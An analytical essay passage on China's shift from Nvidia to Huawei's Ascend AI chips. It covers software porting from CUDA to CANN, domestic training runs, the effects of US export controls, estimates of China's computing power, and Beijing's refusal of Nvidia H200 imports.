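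Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But each supernode uses hundreds or thousands of chips, which Huawei is struggling to make. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off its plans to sell AI chips abroad.

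### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for a chip directly. The framework breaks a model into standard operations and passes each one to a kernel, a small program for a particular kind of chip. CUDA already has a kernel for almost every operation. To move a model to Ascend, engineers must find equivalent kernels in CANN, write any that are missing, and change how the model uses memory and divides its work among chips. Then they have to check that the model still gives the right results, and find the cause when it doesn't.

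Moving CUDA code to older Ascend chips was harder because they required a different style of programming. Engineers had to arrange data in blocks for a single instruction to process, whereas CUDA programmers write instructions for one small task and the hardware runs thousands of copies. Huawei used some of its scarce silicon to support the CUDA style in the 950. That should make code easier to move, but it doesn't replace the years of tuning in Nvidia's libraries.

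Software tuning can matter almost as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Better software could therefore make up for much of Huawei's disadvantage, although Nvidia's software will improve too.

FlagOS, open-source software from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sits between models and chips so that developers can write code once and run it on many brands of chip. According to Chi and Xu (2026) in the Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 makers, and engineers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day.

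The other is same-day or "Day 0" adaptation, in which chipmakers prepare support for a model before its release. When the AI company SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported it at once. In another Global Times article, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, Chen (2026) concedes that this is "not plug-and-play", since each chip still needs its own tuning. A customer can start testing immediately but may have to wait longer for good performance. Same-day support also mainly helps with inference and does little for a company that wants to train a new model.

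CANN could improve fastest if demanding customers use it. Leading AI companies have done much to improve Nvidia's software by pushing its chips to their limits and exposing faults, which Nvidia then fixes in its code or its next design. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could do the same for Huawei. They have a strong reason to tune their code closely to the chip because they are short of computing power, and many publish their models openly, which helps Huawei's engineers see what future hardware must handle. This is good evidence for the buyers premise, but it applies mainly to a few expert users. Huawei is unlikely to learn much about training from a ministry that runs a chatbot on Ascend.

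China's shift to domestic AI chips and software is at an early stage. Huawei has made CANN, its AI chip software, open source and reports 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips. Epoch AI still judges CANN to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA and finds that Chinese AI companies choose Nvidia when they can.

### What Chinese developers have trained and run

Inference is the easiest work to move to Chinese chips, which now do it commercially. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend. Chi and Xu report that one card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card that cost $32,000 would earn back its price in about 76 days of continuous use, not counting electricity, servers and staff. The developer Zhipu also says it ran its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on 100,000 domestic chips in a trial before release. That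 trial was inference, although Chen presents it as a sign of progress in training.

Training is harder because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and one fault can halt them all. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

By June 2026, a team from Huawei and three research institutions had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, or internal numbers. Post-training is the shorter stage that refines a model after it has learned from bulk data. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cites a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which didn't list DeepSeek as part of the team. Because Huawei's own specialists took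 part, the result doesn't show that a customer could do the same.

Domestic chips were next used for pre-training, the first and most demanding stage of training. In mid-June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. That month, the delivery company Meituan finished the full training of LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of about 50,000 domestic chips, according to Chi and Xu. ByteDance has confirmed that it also pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips.

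China Telecom's training run has the most public detail. In late November the state-owned operator livestreamed its training system for three days, showing more than 8,000 Ascend cards at work. In early December it released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them at a time. Chi and Xu, citing media reports, say China Telecom trained it from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, a Chinese alternative to PyTorch. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei also altered the model's design to suit the chips, which, together with other tuning, raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent.

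These runs show that Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia, which was in doubt after R2. It is less clear whether they can do so at a competitive cost and speed. Chi and Xu give no cost or duration for the LongCat or Xing runs, and no comparison with the same job on Nvidia chips. The largest models also need far more computing power than China Telecom used. Its 8,192 chips have the rated computing power of about 6,500 H100s, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as Xing. Meituan's cluster is closer to the size that leading developers need.

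In September, The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and relied more on domestic ones to run them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

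## Does substitution help or hurt China in the AI race?

Some critics say American export controls pushed China into building the chip industry that Washington wanted to hold back. Others say Beijing is hurting China's AI companies by turning away chips they want to buy. Both could be right, because American policy may have started a shift to domestic chips that now hurts China more than it helps.

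### Did the export controls backfire?

In May 2025, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang called US export controls a failure that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development" (Wang and Ma, 2025, *China vows to counter US curbs on AI chips*). He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 percent, down from 95 percent when Joe Biden took office. He later put it at zero and said that conceding a market the size of China's had "largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

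On this view, the controls protect Huawei from foreign competition, as a trade barrier would. Companies that can't get Nvidia's best chips buy Huawei's instead, and their money and feedback help Huawei improve its chips. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025), in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, wrote that China had sharply increased its chip investment after the controls began, and that its willingness to reject Nvidia's chips showed confidence in the results. Ng also worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China learns to do without Taiwanese factories before the United States does, a blockade or an earthquake there would hurt the United States more than China.

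Huang has an obvious commercial interest, and Nvidia's market share is a poor test of the controls. Washington wanted to limit China's advanced computing, which it could do even if Nvidia lost every Chinese customer. The controls defeat their purpose only if they leave China with more computing power than open trade would have, and so far they have left it with less. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up China's chip development later.

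Defenders of the controls add that China wanted self-reliance long before 2022. Chan cites a 2014 plan to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. But Paul Triolo, in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), rejects the claim that China had always aggressively pursued self-reliance in this industry. He argues that Chinese chip factories had to compete at the cutting edge, so without the controls they would have stayed reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools. He expects that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support, which he says was inconceivable in 2022.

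Events since July 2025 are harder for Huang to explain. Washington reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200, which should have exposed Huawei to competition again, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Chinese policy now maintains the protected market that American controls may have created for Huawei.

Export limits on AI chips bring Huawei customers, but limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory restrict how many it can serve. The equipment limits also create protected demand for Chinese toolmakers, and Triolo's evidence is strongest on this point. If those toolmakers one day enable SMIC to produce advanced chips freely, the controls will have defeated their own purpose.

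Whether the export controls caused substitution or only sped it up depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Two memory makers under the same government provide a partial test. According to American Affairs, YMTC lost access to American equipment in 2022 and CXMT in January 2025. If the controls drove substitution, each company's purchases of Chinese tools should have jumped around the time it lost access, whereas if Chinese policy drove it, both companies' purchases should have risen together. The test is imperfect because CXMT could see what had happened to YMTC and may have switched early.

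The controls mostly leave older kinds of chip alone, yet China has about 30 percent of the world market for them, according to a Rhodium Group figure in DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). Chinese industrial policy can evidently build a large chip business without an embargo, although older chips are much easier to make. China would probably have developed competitive AI chips eventually even without the controls, which probably led companies to accept them sooner. For chipmaking tools, Triolo makes a good case that the controls did more than speed up acceptance.

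### How scarce is computing power?

China must now decide whether to keep refusing foreign chips. Supporters of refusal say that guaranteed buyers help Chinese chipmakers learn faster, and that dependence on Nvidia gives Washington leverage over China. Trivium China called the refusal of Nvidia's H200s "a huge mistake" that protects chipmakers "at the direct expense of AI model companies", which are the chipmakers' only customers. Wendy Chang of MERICS called the policy "a giant bet" that Chinese chips are good enough to keep the country's AI progress on course.

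There is plenty of evidence that AI development is suffering. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai developer MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters. Three days later MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave it 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it, Chi and Xu report. 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026) lists other obstacles, including immature model designs and a lack of high-quality data. Yan still thought M4 was probably the best model in China.

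MiniMax (2026) says that scarce high-bandwidth memory shaped the design of its M4 model. As a model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far, and for long documents this record can fill a chip's memory. M4's record takes a quarter as much space for each piece of text as the previous version's, and M4 moves most of it to ordinary solid-state drives. MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT produces three times as much text as a rival model, Kimi K3.1, does on Nvidia's GB300, a chip with nearly eight times the computing speed. But the comparison changes both the model and the chip, so a fair test of the hardware would run M4 on both chips.

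M4 suggests that scarcity can make engineers inventive. This is a weak argument for refusing H200s, though, because a model that uses memory sparingly would also get more out of Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave investors a similar account in May. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), he named computing power as the one thing keeping China's top developers from catching their American rivals. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, according to Fortune (2026), but people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek paused its fundraising partly because reports of the remarks frustrated Liang. This makes the transcript more likely to be at least partly genuine.

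Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, suspended new subscriptions to its premium services because it lacked computing power. The price of smuggled Nvidia chips more than doubled in the six months to July. *Huawei’s AI Chips Unveiled Again* (추, 2026) reports both, summarising a Wall Street Journal article.

Yan and Liang complained about a shortage but did not openly criticize Beijing's part in it. Chinese executives have reason to be careful. 추 writes that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the largest AI companies that Beijing would treat a refusal to use domestic chips as treason. Officials disagree about how to pursue self-reliance. According to American Affairs, the industry ministry worries that Ding and the planning agency have given Huawei too much influence, and other chip companies are wary of its growing dominance.

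Revenue is a weaker sign of scarcity. Trivium China put the revenue of Chinese AI developers at roughly a hundredth of their American rivals'. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Epoch AI includes indirect income from cloud services and advertising, which may explain some of the difference between the estimates. Chan points out that Chinese companies would earn less even with enough chips, because many give their models away.

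### China's total against America's

Estimates of China's computing power count different things:

| Whose figure | What it counts | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus capacity rented abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022 | About 10% of the world's, against 72% for the US |
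| Bernstein, in 추 | National total in 2025 | About 14% of the US total |
| Industry data, in Chi and Xu | "Intelligent computing power", September 2026 | 2,592 exaflops |

The first three estimates are closer than they seem. Epoch AI's shares put China at 14 percent of the American total, as Bernstein does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrives at 14 percent, but of the world total (2.8 million out of 20 million). Without rented capacity, that share falls to 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so the two aren't independent. Better support comes from a colleague who estimated how much computing power Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's range is still wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

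The Chinese figure is harder to convert into H100s because Chi and Xu don't give the precision of the calculations. The total would equal about 1.3 million H100s if officials count 8-bit calculations, or 2.6 million if they count 16-bit ones, which an H100 does at half the speed. The total had grown 146 percent in a year, so China has a shortage despite very rapid expansion.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. ChinaTalk puts the total for all chips inside China at about 1.8 million.

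### Why Chinese models are still close

Chinese developers appear to trail by months, despite having so much less computing power. Chan put the gap at "several months or more". In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download) at cybersecurity tasks, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China and a group of American-aligned economies as level on AI models. Its measure includes how widely people use the models as well as how capable they are, which favours cheap Chinese ones.

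Chinese companies built many of these models with Nvidia's chips, so the results don't show that China can do without Nvidia. In ChinaTalk's count, domestic chips supply about 900,000 H100-equivalents, just under a third of the total. Legally bought foreign chips supply 460,000, smuggled ones 450,000 and rented capacity about a million. Epoch AI puts the smuggled figure higher, at 660,000. Counting in H100-equivalents also undervalues the 1.5 million H20s that China bought, which calculate slowly but run finished models well because their memory is fast.

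Efficiency partly explains why Chinese models are close to American ones. Chan describes methods that let a model skip most of a long text, less precise numbers that take up less memory, and mixture-of-experts designs. Chinese developers have also used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies accuse several of them of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation can't account for all their progress, since they have published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

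China's efficiency advantage will last regardless of US policy, but its other advantages are more fragile. Nvidia chips already in China will age, and the November 2026 rule puts much of the rented capacity at risk. Chinese models could therefore fall further behind over the next year or two even if nothing goes wrong at Huawei.

### A cost now for a possible gain later

The 600,000 H200s that had piled up in Hong Kong by November would add roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents to China's computing power if China accepted them, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. That is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and it would raise ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China by a third.

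More chips would help developers experiment as well as serve customers. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days. This final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing power, with the rest going to tests and smaller trial models, so the whole project would occupy the cluster for at least 245 days. The H200's rated speed is twice the 950DT's, which could save a developer months. Cunningham concludes that export controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design models and what they pay, more than whether they can build them.

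Huawei gets few extra sales in return for these losses, because it already has more orders than it can fill. Supporters of refusal can answer that it matters who Huawei's customers are. If ByteDance could fill its data centres with H200s, its best engineers would probably keep writing code for CUDA, and Huawei would learn from less demanding users. Toolmakers and chip factories also plan years ahead, so a promise to keep Nvidia out may persuade them to invest when a temporary shortage would not.

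These are reasonable arguments for reserving some work for Chinese chips, but they don't justify leaving hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong while AI companies turn customers away. Beijing could let more of them in on the condition that buyers also train and run models on domestic chips. The worry about American leverage does little to weaken this case, since chips already installed would keep working through an embargo.

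The benefit of better domestic chips is also years away, and AI companies would have to endure the shortage until then. Triolo thinks the Huawei founder's goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2028 is attainable in some areas, but that full freedom from American technology remains "quite distant". Bernstein expects most of the gap in computing power to remain through 2030, according to 추. Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up.

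Rhodium Group and Chan both argue that China is competing to spread AI throughout its economy rather than to build the most powerful model. The government's "AI+" plan targets 70 percent penetration by 2027, a goal Rhodium Group finds vague. Cheap models that run on domestic chips and are nearly as good as the leading ones could serve many factories and offices well. But widespread use also takes a lot of computing power, as Moonshot found when it had to stop accepting subscribers.

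### Could Huawei sell its chips abroad?

Foreign sales would bring Huawei more revenue and more users to test its software. But in May 2025, Washington warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American export controls. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the restrictions could be breaking Chinese law, as Wang and Ma report. A data-centre operator in a third country could face legal trouble with the United States for using Huawei's chips, or with China for rejecting them on American orders.

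Huawei has little to sell foreign buyers for now, because demand at home led it to put off its plans for foreign AI chip sales. But Chinese AI can spread without those chips. Chan notes that developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models, which they can run on their own machines. The research firm TrendForce, cited by DW, estimated that Chinese platforms held about 15 percent of the world market for AI models in late 2025.

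Rhodium Group expects China to become the default supplier of AI-connected industrial equipment in many developing countries, but only if foreign markets stay open to it. Wealthy economies could agree on security standards that shut out Chinese technology, leaving China's factories with more capacity than they can use. This risk is greater for devices and telecoms equipment than for AI chips, because Huawei can't make chips fast enough to meet demand. If Beijing let in more of Nvidia's H200 chips, Huawei could export some of its own without worsening the shortage at home.
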